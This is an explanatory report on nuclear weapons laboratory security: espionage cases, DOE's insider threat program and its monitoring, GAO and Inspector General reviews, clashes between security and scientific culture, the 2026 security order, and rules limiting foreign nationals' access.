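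Reporting by colleagues also matters more than the lack of tips suggests. A colleague gave investigators an accurate warning about Mascheroni in 1988, and DOE took away Mascheroni's access. Twenty years later, he tried to recruit former colleagues by telling them he was working with a company. He explained to Jimenez that they were patriots who would report him if they knew the truth. The risk of being reported did not stop him, but it made assembling a team harder.

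The short detection times in the table are probably misleading, because people who offer secrets to strangers tend to be caught quickly, if they are caught at all. The Secret papers in Mascheroni's house suggest that theft without such an offer can go undetected for much longer. If he took them before leaving Los Alamos in 1988, they had been there for over 20 years, and nothing in the court record suggests that the laboratory had noticed they were gone.

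### Cases that never reach a court

The Justice Department announces prosecutions one at a time, so a list based on its announcements may miss some. It will also leave out most incidents that laboratories handle internally. DOE counted about 100 serious incidents in 2017, far more than the known prosecutions since 2000, though many of those incidents were probably accidents. An employer can also dismiss a dishonest employee, or let one resign, without the public learning of it. DOE had not issued another annual report on its insider threat program by 2023, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

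Other cases may never come to trial because a trial could reveal secrets. The case against Wen Ho Lee weakened partly because he asked to use classified evidence. Lawyers call this tactic "graymail", although a defendant may have a good reason to want the evidence. The government does not publish a list of suspects it decided not to charge in order to protect secrets.

A short sentence does not necessarily mean the crime was minor. Mascheroni, Toebbe and Toebbe's wife Diana all tried to sell Restricted Data and pleaded guilty. Mascheroni received five years. Toebbe received more than 19 years and Diana more than 21, according to the Department of Justice's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and Wife Sentenced for Espionage-Related Offenses*. The Toebbes had first negotiated much shorter terms, but the judge rejected those agreements as too lenient.

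Prosecutors have never charged anyone with giving China the design information on the W88, so there has probably been at least one insider whom the government never identified.

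## How does the Energy Department's insider threat program work, and has it worked?

DOE created its insider threat program in 2014 to bring together what different offices already knew about the same person. A supervisor may know that an employee is angry about a missed promotion, while the IT staff know that the employee is copying files. Nobody had put such clues together in the Wen Ho Lee case, and for most of its first decade the program did not reliably do so either. DOE rewrote the program's rules in December 2024, but there is still little public evidence of how many insiders it catches.

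### Twenty-six standards

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, after the Army analyst's leak. The order required each agency to name a senior official to oversee the protection of classified information and set up a program to detect and prevent insider threats. It also created the National Insider Threat Task Force, led jointly by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. In November 2012 the task force issued 26 minimum standards under six headings: a senior official in charge, trained program staff, access to relevant records, monitoring of computer users, central analysis and response, and awareness training for employees.

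The 26 standards describe what an agency must set up, such as a training course or an annual report, so an agency could meet them all without identifying any insider threats.

The Department of Energy's *Insider Threat Program* (2014) is the order that set up the department's program. It went further than the president had asked, covering threats to people, buildings and nuclear material as well as to classified information. DOE intended the program to connect its existing protective measures rather than add new ones.

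### How a tip travels

The Department of Energy's *Insider Threat Program* (2024), which replaced an earlier order, sets the current rules. Suppose a system administrator at Livermore, bitter about a missed promotion, starts staying late and copying files from other people's projects, and a colleague reports it.

The tip goes to Livermore's local insider threat working group. Every site must have one, with members from counterintelligence, human resources, physical security, personnel security and computing, as well as federal officials and a chair. At the weapons sites, most members work for contractors.

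The site's counterintelligence officer reviews the case first and decides whether it might involve foreign spying or international terrorism. Nobody else may act until the officer has decided, except in an emergency such as a threat to someone's life or missing plutonium. The rule presumably exists because a careless conversation with human resources could warn a spy. If the officer sees a foreign connection, the case stays with counterintelligence, which may bring in the FBI. The working group's chair learns only what their clearance and need-to-know allow.

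If there is no such connection, the group can look at the administrator's personnel file, security records and supervisor's notes. It then decides which office should act. Human resources might deal with the grievance while the computer staff restrict the administrator's access.

The group must also report "significant and substantiated" concerns in any of 11 categories to DOE's Analysis and Referral Center. The categories include espionage, violence, unexplained wealth, lying on security forms and deliberate misuse of computers, the last of which would probably cover the copying. The Center keeps the department's central record and combines it with monitoring data and reports from elsewhere. It might discover, for instance, that the administrator had caused similar trouble at Sandia, which Livermore may not have known.

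A case can also start at the Center if its analysts notice the copying first. They assess the evidence and, if there is enough, send a referral to Livermore's working group. The group must acknowledge the referral and send an update every 30 days until it resolves the case. The analysts need these updates to learn which of their alerts pointed to real problems.

### What the monitoring records

Continuous vetting searches records such as arrests and debts, so it would miss the administrator's copying. DOE relies on user activity monitoring for that. At a minimum, the software must be able to record:

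- every keystroke
- the full content of applications, including email and data moved in or out
- images of the screen
- the movement of files, through "file shadowing", which follows a document even after someone renames or moves it

It must also send an alert when a user does something that security staff have chosen as a trigger, such as copying an unusually large number of files. File shadowing might have helped in the Lee case, although the large archives he made could have been harder to track.

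The Center monitors classified systems that connect to DOE's wider networks. Each site uses Center-approved software to monitor its stand-alone systems and passes on what it finds. DOE must monitor all classified systems, but unclassified ones only where feasible.

Monitoring is fairly cheap per person. According to GAO, DOE's contractor quoted prices, including staff, from about $40 million over five years for 20,000 users to $68 million for 100,000. That is about $400 per user each year at the smaller scale and $140 at the larger. Finding enough people to examine the alerts may be harder. The counterintelligence office wanted 20 more analysts. If 100,000 users each set off one false alarm a year, those 20 would each have to clear 5,000, or about 20 every working day, leaving little time for each alarm.

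### What reviewers found in 2023

In May 2023, almost nine years after DOE set up the program, GAO reported that it still failed seven of the 26 standards. DOE's own assessment office had concluded in 2021 that the program was in the first of three stages of development. The 2024 order has a rule for each failing:

| Unmet standard | Problem in 2023 | Rule since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee training | DOE did not require it every year | Within 30 days of starting, then yearly |
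| Proof of training | Many contractors kept their own records, so DOE could not fully check | Sites must verify completion and supply records on request |
| Oversight reviews | No formal independent reviews | Regular reviews, as often as the senior official decides |
| Monitoring of classified networks | Incomplete | All classified systems, including stand-alone ones |
| Access to sensitive records | No procedure for requesting them | Sites must write one |
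| Staff training in privacy and civil liberties | Informal and uneven | Normally within a year of assignment, then yearly |
| Annual report | None since the report on 2017 | Yearly report to the Secretary |

The monitoring gap was probably the most serious. DOE did not know how many stand-alone classified networks it had, so it could not say what share it was monitoring. Isolating a network helps keep out hackers but does little to stop an insider who is allowed to use it. Officials said they could still respond to a problem on an unmonitored network if they learned of it some other way, which might mean waiting for a colleague to notice.

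Since 2015, four outside and internal reviewers had given DOE about 50 findings and recommendations. One reviewer was a NASA team that specializes in independent checks of complex systems, and NASA received about $1.3 million for the work. In September 2021, the team told DOE that 16 of the 18 risks it had identified in 2015 remained unresolved. NASA stopped its review the next month because of the lack of progress, and in 2022 it ended a second agreement that should have lasted until 2025. DOE officials had told the team that written procedures were unnecessary because staff already knew what to do. They also objected that more documentation could lead to more accountability.

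DOE had its own 55-task plan but had completed only ten tasks by the end of 2019, when it stopped tracking its progress. In 2021 a senior security official told staff to stop drafting the next plan. Money was also short. The program office's budget averaged $3 million a year, and the local working groups had no dedicated funding.

### Reports that never arrived

Two months before GAO's report, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Energy’s Insider Threat Analysis and Referral Center* (2023) found that information was failing to move in either direction between the Center and the working groups. The groups did not consistently send the Center what they knew. The Center's director told inspectors that one reason was contractors' fear of losing their contracts. This account is secondhand and comes from the office that was missing the reports, but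 it is plausible, because a contractor that reports a dangerous employee also reveals to its customer that it hired one.

The working groups gave GAO more mundane explanations. One chair said there was no proper system for sending reports, because the Center's database accepted only counterintelligence matters. Another said their site reported nothing directly to the Center. DOE guidance asked for prompt reports, but following it was voluntary. Sandia had not put the 2014 order into its operating contract, though the other seven nuclear weapons sites had.

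The Center also had trouble getting answers, and the working groups had sent it no updates on four of the referrals that the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General examined. The senior official in charge of the whole program knew even less. He worked in the security office and lacked the clearance to enter the rooms of the intelligence office, which the Center was part of. He could have received emails about referrals through a classified account, but he had never asked for one. He relied on the Center's deputy director to tell him about the most severe cases.

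These gaps make DOE's count of about 250 incidents in 2017 hard to trust. Los Alamos was averaging about 40 a year in 2000, with 8,000 staff. At that rate, a department of 130,000 people would have about 650. The comparison is rough, because the two counts may use different definitions of an incident and many DOE employees never handle secrets. But it fits the evidence that some sites were not reporting what they knew.

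### What the 2024 order fixed

The new order gives local working groups 14 specific duties, up from four vague ones in the 2014 order. DOE must include the new order's requirements in every laboratory's operating contract, and contractors that violate the parts protecting classified information can face fines. The Center now formally reports to the program's senior official, though it may not in practice.

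By May 2026 GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations. One closure reflects something DOE had actually done, which was to produce annual reports for 2022 and 2023. The other four rest mainly on the wording of the new order:

- The senior official now oversees the Center.
- All parts of the department have defined duties in a single program.
- Contractors have detailed instructions.
- The heads of DOE's offices must identify the resources they devote to insider threats.

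The last of these is the least convincing. DOE's 2014 order already required its programs to identify their resources, and GAO found in 2023 that they had not. The old order also called for annual reports, a single Center and monitoring of classified networks. DOE had therefore failed to follow its own instructions for years, so clearer instructions are only a partial remedy.

GAO still considers two recommendations partly addressed. DOE has promised a system for tracking reviewers' advice, with quarterly updates, but GAO has yet to see it working. DOE must also assess what staff, money and equipment the program needs. That may have become harder, because more than 3,500 of the department's 15,705 employees left in 2025, according to Federal News Network's *There’s new leadership at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency* (2025). The total does not show how many worked on insider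 threats.

DOE allowed 180 days to add the order to contracts, and at least some contractors met that deadline. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* shows that the particle physics laboratory's contract included the order about a week early. Putting it into practice has probably taken longer. DOE's *2026 DOE Insider Threat Program Annual Workshop Agenda* lists separate sessions in May 2026 on how NNSA's sites and the science laboratories should implement the order, almost a year after sites were due to finish. However, sites could ask for more time, and some attendees may have been refining a system that already worked.

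Contractors still have a reason to keep quiet, though DOE could count prompt reports in their favor when it sets fees or considers new contracts.

### The intelligence office takes over

In September 2025, DOE moved the program from the security office to the intelligence office. An order approved in February (Department of Energy, 2026) then made the director of intelligence and counterintelligence the program's senior official. By May, the workshop agenda listed the deputy director for counterintelligence under that title, so the director may have delegated the job. Either way, the program's senior official now works in the same office as the Center and should have no trouble getting into its rooms.

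The change goes against 2022 advice from the Director of National Intelligence, who told DOE that an effective program should not be subordinate to either security or counterintelligence and recommended a separate office. The advice is reasonable because most known incidents are mistakes, and many of the rest stem from grievances or money trouble. An office that specializes in foreign spies may give these cases less attention. A supervisor may also be reluctant to tell an intelligence office about an employee who seems depressed.

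Still, the old arrangement failed so badly that the move is probably an improvement. A separate office reporting to the Secretary would have been better in principle, but it would have needed money and authority that DOE had for years refused to provide. Like NNSA's place inside DOE, the new arrangement will depend on cooperation between offices with separate chains of command.

The intelligence director must cooperate with GAO and the inspector general, but may apply need-to-know restrictions "as appropriate". If officials interpret this broadly, reviewers may struggle to find the kinds of failures they exposed in 2023.

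### Is it catching insiders?

GAO's closed recommendations show that DOE has better rules and has resumed its annual reports. GAO did not set out to test whether the monitoring software would detect the Livermore administrator or whether the working group would act in time, so the closures are not evidence of either.

The prosecutions since 2000 don't show whether the program has worked either, because it could have stopped people without a prosecution, for example by resolving a grievance or removing someone's access.

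Real spies are too rare for DOE to calculate a useful success rate, so it would learn more from staged tests. It could ask trusted employees to copy decoy files on a random sample of classified networks, without warning the analysts, and record how many attempts the software flagged and how long each working group took to respond. These tests would show whether the system can catch a careless thief, but they would reveal little about whether it can catch a patient spy who reads only what the job allows.

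DOE could also publish the number of referrals each year, how each case began and how long it took to resolve. These totals would reveal little to a spy, but they would show whether colleagues, supervisors or software provide most of the useful leads, and so where more funding would help most.

### The privacy objection

Software that records every keystroke can capture a message to a doctor or a complaint about a manager. DOE's list of possible warning signs includes "significant disgruntlement" and signs of a serious mental health crisis. An engineer who keeps objecting to unsafe work could look disgruntled to a manager who ignores the objections. Other employees may avoid asking for mental health help if they think doing so will put them in a central file.

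The Department of Energy's 2024 order includes several safeguards. Only program staff who need the records may see them, and the program must respect whistleblower protections. DOE's chief privacy officer must assess the program's privacy risks every year. On stand-alone classified systems, a site must consult its lawyers before approving the triggers for alerts. Banners must warn users that they may be monitored, which also avoids the confusion that kept the FBI from searching Lee's computer.

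For classified networks, these safeguards seem adequate if DOE follows them. People who use those networks handle government secrets, know they are monitored, and can send personal messages elsewhere. The objection is stronger for unclassified networks, which DOE planned in 2023 to monitor fully by 2027, because many of their users have no clearance. The national standards do not require this monitoring, although the task force recommends it. DOE could reasonably record less there, for instance by tracking large transfers of sensitive files without saving everyone's keystrokes.

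Sites have fallen short of the rules before. In 2022 one working group's chair told GAO that members received regular briefings on civil liberties, while another chair said their site provided no training beyond what headquarters had offered. The February 2026 order also calls for a civil liberties and privacy officer for DOE's intelligence work. The intelligence director appoints that officer and also runs the program, so the officer may have to challenge their boss's program.

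## Do security rules conflict with the way scientists work?

Officials and scientists have long disagreed about why the weapons laboratories keep having security problems. Some blame the scientists and think managers have to make them comply. The Rudman panel wrote in 1999 of "a culture of arrogance", and a director of Los Alamos later said much the same about his own staff. Others blame the rules, arguing that many exist mainly to give inspectors something to check, and that these rules waste effort, drive out talented people and weaken the loyalty on which security depends.

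A scientist who finds a rule silly may know the work well but know little about who is trying to steal it, so a laboratory can't let each employee decide which rules to follow. But vetting and monitoring miss a great deal, so the laboratory also needs employees who are careful when nobody is watching and who admit their mistakes.

### An anthropologist at Livermore

Some of the best evidence on how weapons scientists live with secrecy comes from the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson. He was a peace activist until a Livermore scientist impressed him in a debate. Three years later, in 1987, he moved to Livermore to study the laboratory's scientists, according to MIT News. He spent two and a half years there, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), and published a book about the scientists in 1996.

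Gusterson used ethnography, which means living among a group, talking to its members at length and observing their daily lives. He had no clearance, so he could not watch anyone handle secret documents.

The University of California Press summary of Gusterson's *Nuclear Rites* describes a culture of "ritualized secrecy" and "disciplined emotions". Gusterson argued that background investigations, badges and locked safes kept information from foreigners and also marked the scientists as members of a trusted group, and that people who could not discuss their work at home grew closer to their colleagues. This was true of liberals as well as conservatives, and a number of the scientists were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War.

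This makes it hard to believe that weapons scientists generally resent secrecy. It doesn't show how well they followed the rules, because someone can be proud of keeping secrets and still forget to lock a safe. If Gusterson was right, though, managers who treat cleared scientists as suspects may damage the sense of membership that makes them careful. His fieldwork can't prove this, because proof would require comparing laboratories that treated their staff differently.

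### The Hamre commission

In October 2000, after the Wen Ho Lee case and the loss of two hard drives at Los Alamos, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson set up a commission to study science and security at all of DOE's laboratories. John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense, led its 19 members. They included the physicist Burton Richter and former CIA director William Webster, according to the American Institute of Physics. The commission visited laboratories, heard from scientists and security staff, and reported in May 2002.

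The Commission on Science and Security found that scientists and security officials agreed on more than they realized. It met no scientist who thought it unimportant to protect national security information, and no security official who thought scientists could do without outside contacts. The two groups disagreed about what needed protection, how much it needed and how to provide it.

In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Hamre described the loss of trust between security staff and scientists. Security staff thought scientists did not appreciate the threats and needed detailed rules, while scientists thought security staff cared more about demonstrating compliance than about protecting secrets. After the scandals at Los Alamos, DOE also imposed new measures on laboratories that did no secret work. Hamre compared the department's sensitive work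 to a few islands in an ocean of unclassified science, and warned that trying to guard the whole ocean would leave the islands poorly protected.

The commission wanted each laboratory director to be responsible for security as well as science. DOE would set goals and check results without prescribing every method. The commission also wanted a "zero tolerance" policy that left room for judgment. It still called for rigorous oversight, and Hamre argued that the laboratories should periodically verify that cleared employees still deserved trust.

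The commission gathered its evidence through visits and discussions, so that evidence is stronger on trust and morale than on how much the rules reduced research. DOE said it had already begun to implement 39 of the 45 recommendations. Two years later, the director of Los Alamos took nearly the opposite approach.

### "I don't care how many people I have to fire"

Peter Nanos, a retired admiral with a doctorate in physics, shut down Los Alamos in July 2004 over two supposedly missing disks and a laser injury. He told employees that some powerful members of Congress thought academic culture was incompatible with running a high-security laboratory. *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?* (Holian, 2004) quotes him on the "willful flouting of the rules": "I don't care how many people I have to fire to make it stop." Nanos also called some of his staff "cowboys" and "buttheads"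 and said he would restart the laboratory with ten people if necessary.

By mid-September the laboratory had fired four people and punished eight others, according to Physics Today's *LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low* (2004). Employees collected money for their colleagues' legal fees. The Los Angeles Times' *A Nuclear Lab's 'Cowboy Culture'* (2004) reported that some employees put "Striving for a Work-free Safe Zone" bumper stickers on their cars.

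Doug Roberts, a computer scientist at the laboratory, set up a blog where staff criticized Nanos in thousands of mostly anonymous posts, according to the Daily Bruin (2005). One named critic accused Nanos of intimidating people who were trying to carry out difficult safety procedures and called his treatment of employees "vindictive and abusive", according to Electricity Forum's *Atomic lab chief feels power of blog*.

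Staff distrust of Los Alamos management soon extended to the mail. The physicist Brad Holian had criticized the shutdown in the December 2004 issue of *Physics Today*, and 59 percent of the magazine's 414 subscribers at the laboratory never received that issue. In February, only 2.6 percent missed theirs. Holian said in Physics Today's *Missing Magazines Highlight Staff Distrust of Los Alamos Management* (2005) that almost everyone assumed malice, although a couple of years earlier they would have blamed the mailroom. The laboratory said it would never keep such publications from employees, and the cause may well have been innocent.

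Nanos resigned in May 2005, after about two years as director, and took a job at the Defense Department.

### Was Los Alamos unusually careless?

Holian checked the "cowboy" charge against federal injury records. In 2003 Los Alamos had 1.9 injuries needing medical attention for every 100 person-years of work. Oak Ridge had 2.3, Sandia 3.2 and Livermore 3.3. The Los Alamos rate had fallen from 5.6 in 1997.

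These figures make it unlikely that Los Alamos was exceptionally reckless about everyday safety. But an average made up largely of minor injuries is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster, and Nanos was also reacting to accidents that had nearly killed people. The figures are even weaker evidence about security. Holian acknowledged that he had only anecdotes about security compliance, but argued that people who are careful about safety are probably careful with secrets. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a chemist who is careless with acid gets burned but may never notice any consequence of being careless with a disk.

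Holian's better argument was that Sandia and DOE's Albuquerque office had also reported missing classified media within the previous year. Lockheed Martin, an industrial company, ran Sandia at the time, so academic culture does not explain bad inventories very well.

### What the shutdown achieved

Injuries at Los Alamos rose during the shutdown. *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership* (Holian, 2005) reported an injury rate of 2.0 for the first half of 2004 and 2.5 for the first nine months. If people worked about the same number of hours each quarter, the rate from July to September must have been about 3.5. In a workforce of 14,000, that would mean roughly 120 injuries in the quarter instead of the 70 expected at the earlier rate, an increase too large to be chance.

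Holian blamed stress and the rush to meet artificial deadlines. Or employees may have begun reporting small injuries they would once have ignored, because managers had just told everyone to take safety seriously. Either way, the injury figures do not show that the shutdown made people safer in its first few months.

The effect on security is also hard to establish. The Daily Bruin reported that the shutdown and the stricter rules that followed had reduced the risks. By 2005 Los Alamos had far fewer disks and counted them every day. But it had begun destroying disks before the shutdown, and it could have introduced daily counts without stopping work. In 2007 GAO found that NNSA still could not demonstrate that it was meeting all its security objectives at every site.

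The archivist's flash drive, which police found in 2006, is probably the strongest evidence against discipline as a general remedy, because threatening to fire more people would not have closed the computer ports that the laboratory had left open.

### Did people leave, or stop reporting mistakes?

The blog's banner claimed that the shutdown had caused an exodus of talented staff. LANL: The Corporate Story (2008), a blog, reposted a news report from the time in which a laboratory spokesman confirmed a spike in retirement inquiries but did not expect a mass exodus. An old Wikipedia article, which New Energy Times reproduces, mentions a large spike in actual retirements in 2005, but this is weak evidence.

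Even reliable figures would not show how many people left because of Nanos, since a simple count of retirements does not record people's reasons. The University of California's contract was about to expire, and employees did not know what a new contractor would do to their pensions. Larry Creamer, an engineer with 28 years of service, retired immediately after a staff meeting in July 2004 because he had heard rumors that his pension was at risk. Holian, by contrast, decided to retire because he had lost confidence in the university's management.

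Punishment can also discourage people from reporting mistakes. According to Holian, Nanos threatened to close the laboratory over any future safety or security infraction, which gave employees a strong reason to keep quiet.

There seems to be no published study of how punishment affects reporting at the weapons laboratories. The closest evidence comes from hospitals. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, studied medication errors in eight hospital units and found more recorded errors in units where nurses rated their managers highly. She concluded that nurses in those units were more willing to admit mistakes. Eight units is a small sample. But a nurse who reports an error doesn't risk a charge under the Atomic Energy Act, so fear of punishment should, if anything, affect reporting more at a weapons laboratory.

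Aviation offers laboratories a practical model for handling mistakes. Since the 1970s, US pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a program run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days, but it can still punish deliberate ones. A laboratory could use a similar rule for mislaid disks and still punish someone who signs a false inventory.

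### The 2026 order

DOE's newest security order, Order 470.7, is closer to Hamre's approach than to Nanos's. The department approved it on August 5, 2026, and it replaces eight security orders. It is part of a wider reform, originally called Project Velocity, whose first phase revised or canceled about 58 directives, according to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026).

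Under the order, the Department of Energy requires each site to have its own security plan, based on the risks there:

1. The contractor analyzes what could go wrong and proposes protective measures.
2. A designated federal official, typically at the local field office, decides whether to approve the plan.
3. The official also decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Federal officials may not delegate this decision to the contractor.
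4. Once approved, the plan is as binding as a DOE order, and the contractor can face fines for violating it.

The plan covers matters such as locks, vault construction, searches at entrances and forbidden items. The federal official also approves how often staff must count nuclear material. Clearances, the Human Reliability Program, the Sigma categories and the insider threat program still have their own department-wide rules. The order therefore changes a site's physical security and material accounting much more than it changes how DOE decides whom to trust.

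There is a good case for letting security rules differ between sites. Livermore gave up its Category I nuclear material in 2012, so it does not need the same guards as a plant that assembles warheads. Rules also accumulate, and laboratory directors complained in January 2026 that officials had often written them in response to a single incident and then found them politically hard to remove (Wilden, *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform*). NNSA's spending on physical security rose from about $360 million in fiscal year 2001 to $728 million in fiscal year 2008, although much of that increase followed the September 11 attacks.

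Kimberly Budil, Livermore's director, hopes the wider reform will help cut the time it takes to refurbish a type of warhead from 10–15 years to about five, according to *Kim Budil* (Salem, 2026). That is ambitious, and security rules are only one of many things that slow the work.

### The last time DOE loosened its rules

DOE and NNSA tried a similar reform between 2009 and 2012. NNSA replaced the department's security directives with its own policies, gave contractors more authority to accept risks, and relied more on contractors to inspect themselves. GAO reported in 2014 that officials had identified $53 million in potential savings, but that sites had not made all the recommended cuts and NNSA had little data on the benefits. Officials and contractors at several sites said some proposals would have cut critical guard posts and patrols.

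In July 2012, three peace activists broke into Y-12. DOE and NNSA later named some of the reforms among the causes. Gregory Friedman, the inspector general, testified that federal officials at NNSA's sites described their approach to contractors as "eyes on, hands off". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that officials who knew repairs were overdue told Friedman's office they "could no longer intervene".

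Friedman also said that when inspectors came to test the Y-12 guards a month after the break-in, one of them found a copy of the written test, with the answers, in a patrol car. A federal security official had not actively reviewed or controlled the test because he did not think that was his job. NNSA then began reinstating the directives it had dropped.

Lighter rules seem to have worked better at the Kansas City Plant, where officials told GAO that the rules had brought several benefits. But that plant makes non-nuclear parts, so a security failure there would usually do less harm.

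The 2026 order avoids one of the earlier mistakes by leaving risk decisions to federal officials. This will help only if those officials have the time and expertise to challenge a laboratory's proposals. NNSA has been losing such people, and an overworked official may simply approve the contractor's plan.

Critics had already objected to a similar DOE order for experimental reactors. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* that it condensed seven security directives, totaling more than 500 pages, into 23. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists thought the result let companies "write their own ticket" on security. Christopher Hanson, a former head of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, pointed out that explicit rules had at least told contractors how to comply. Both objections also apply to Order 470.7, though the weapons laboratories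 have far more experience with nuclear security than a new reactor company.

### When standards differ between sites

Uneven protection of the same information across laboratories is a problem because a spy needs only one copy. Differences in guard schedules between Livermore and Los Alamos are not a problem in themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all three weapons laboratories hold a certain design and that each has a 1 percent chance of losing it in a given year. The chance that at least one loses it is about 3 percent. If one laboratory relaxes its rules and its risk rises to 5 percent, the combined risk rises to about 7 percent, even though the other two are as careful as before.

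Local rules may also make such a weakness harder to see. Under the order, a "violation" is an event in which someone lost or compromised something, or may have. An "infraction" is a lapse that did no such harm but could if nobody corrects it. Each site develops its own criteria for applying these definitions. A contractor employee may approve the criteria, although the site's federal official must approve the plan that contains them. If Los Alamos reports ten violations and Livermore three, DOE may not know whether Livermore is safer or counts differently. Headquarters reviews site plans for consistency with the department's requirements and could use that review to insist on common criteria for incidents.

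For now, sites may also be following different orders, because their contracts change at different times. Fermilab's contract included the new order by August 18, less than two weeks after DOE approved it.

Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, warned in January 2026 that the reforms would last only if the laboratories did their work better while still protecting secrets, nuclear material and people. If they failed, he said, a future administration could bring back the old rules, as NNSA did after the Y-12 break-in.

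## Which foreign nationals may enter the laboratories or use their supercomputers?

Since April 15, 2025, federal law has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas where the weapons laboratories do NNSA's work. DOE's open-science laboratories, which let outside scientists use their equipment, still admit many citizens of these countries. A Chinese doctoral student at an American university can probably get an account on a supercomputer at Oak Ridge after a background check, but may not visit an ordinary office at Los Alamos.

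### The ban at the weapons laboratories

Congress passed the ban in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025. It is now in section 6222 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*. The ban applies to citizens and agents of the four countries, which the law calls "covered foreign nations". It also covers the weapons plants and sites that work on naval reactors. Jay Tilden, the head of DOE's intelligence office, told the House science committee that the department had put the ban into effect quickly.

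The Secretary of Energy, acting through NNSA's administrator, can waive the ban for one person at a time. At least 30 days before the visit, the Secretary must certify to Congress that the visit serves national security, that the visitor will see nothing classified, and that other agencies have helped to reduce the risks. The visitor's background check must also have found no unreported ties to a covered nation's military or intelligence services. Few laboratories will want to seek a waiver for a short visit, such as a seminar talk, because of these requirements.

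The law leaves DOE free to admit some people anyway:

- lawful permanent residents of the United States, or green-card holders
- people involved in inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency
- people exchanging information on nonproliferation or counterterrorism under a binding agreement
- visitors to parts of a site that do no work for NNSA

The exception for permanent residents probably matters most, because it lets a Chinese scientist who has settled in New Mexico keep a job at Los Alamos. A green card is fairly good evidence that someone intends to stay, but it does not protect their parents in China from pressure.

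DOE's version of the ban, in a March 2026 order, is stricter. It covers "any facility" of the three laboratories and does not repeat the exceptions for green-card holders or for buildings that do no NNSA work. Congress preserved DOE's power to admit these people but did not require DOE to admit them, so a cautious security office could turn them away. For example, Sandia and Los Alamos jointly run a nanotechnology center for DOE's Office of Science, and the law and the order seem to differ on whether a Chinese visitor could work there.

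### How DOE reviews everyone else

The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), or Order 142.3C, applies to foreign nationals who want to enter a DOE site or use its unclassified information or technology, including over the internet. It does not apply to public events, dual citizens who hold US citizenship, or most information that is already public.

DOE is most careful about "countries of risk", which include the same four countries as the ban. For a scientist from one of them, the review works like this:

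1. **Request.** The laboratory describes the work, the areas and information involved, the DOE program that benefits, and the proposed dates.
2. **Questionnaire.** The scientist lists ten years of jobs without gaps, all education, publications, coauthors, patents and current funding. They must also disclose money from the government of a country of risk in the past seven years, any service in its military or intelligence agencies, and close relatives who work for it.
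3. **Tracking system.** Staff enter everything in the Foreign Access Central Tracking System, a national database that only US citizens may use.
4. **Indices check.** DOE's intelligence office asks other federal agencies whether they have information about the scientist.
5. **Counterintelligence review.** A local counterintelligence officer advises on the request and uses DOE's list of "organizations of concern", which might include the scientist's former university.
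6. **Decision.** A US citizen with authority at the site, often the laboratory director or someone the director has chosen, approves or refuses.

If the person deciding on access disagrees with the counterintelligence officer about the risk, the case goes to the head of DOE's local office, and can go on to an under secretary if the disagreement continues. A director who wants to recruit someone therefore can't simply ignore a warning.

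Approval lasts at most two years for people from countries on DOE's longer list of sensitive countries, and for anyone who works on a sensitive subject or in a more restricted area. The limit for everyone else is four years. No approval can outlast the person's legal immigration status.

The order counts people as nationals of a country of risk if they were born there, are citizens of it, or work for or represent an organization based there. A Canadian citizen born in Shanghai therefore gets the same review as a Chinese citizen, although the law's ban would apply only if that person were a Chinese agent. Someone born in Shanghai who has become a US citizen needs no review under the order.

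### Sixty days for a job interview

Before late 2025, many foreign nationals could start work while DOE was still reviewing them. DOE then began requiring most reviews to be finished before access, according to Berkeley Lab (2026), and the March order keeps that requirement. Everyone from a sensitive country must now have an indices check completed first, except that scientists from the less worrying sensitive countries may use certain research facilities while they wait. Jefferson Lab (2025), a physics laboratory in Virginia, told its users about the same change in December 2025.

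Congress has said these checks should take no more than 15 days, but DOE recommends allowing 45. Berkeley Lab asks for 60 days, says reviews take nearly that long, and offers no faster route. Fermilab's *FNAP Workflow* (2026) also requires 60 days for countries of risk, but only one to five days for countries that are not sensitive.

A job interview on site counts as a visit and needs its own approval. Two months is a long wait for a Chinese candidate who has an offer from a technology company. Approval at Berkeley does not carry over to another laboratory. Senator Tom Cotton has complained that refusals don't carry over either, so a person whom one director rejects can apply to another. Staff must record each refusal in the national database, so the second laboratory should at least be able to find it.

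### Who may host or supervise

Every visitor needs a host, an employee who understands the work well enough to know what the visitor is doing. Scientists from a country of risk may not host anyone from a sensitive country. A Chinese physicist at Berkeley who invites a former classmate from Beijing must find a colleague to act as host.

Paul Dabbar, DOE's under secretary for science from 2017 to 2021, told a Senate hearing in February 2025 that a Chinese citizen employed at a laboratory could recommend a visiting group from China, and that the laboratory itself might have the power to approve the visit (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*, 2025). The new hosting rule closes part of that gap, but it will not help much if the substitute host signs the form and then leaves the visitor with the employee who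 arranged the invitation.

Scientists from any sensitive country also may not directly supervise a contractor employee who holds a clearance, unless a senior DOE official grants a two-year waiver. The Rudman panel found such supervision in 1999.

### The technology risk matrix

Some research is neither classified nor export-controlled but could still give another country a valuable lead. Since 2018, DOE has listed these subjects in its Science and Technology Risk Matrix, which covers fields such as AI and quantum information science.

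Before submitting a request for someone from a country of risk, the laboratory checks whether the work falls in an area the matrix restricts. If it does, the head of DOE's local office must agree to go ahead, and the laboratory must explain how the visit would benefit the United States. The intelligence office then runs a deeper background check, and an under secretary normally makes the final decision.

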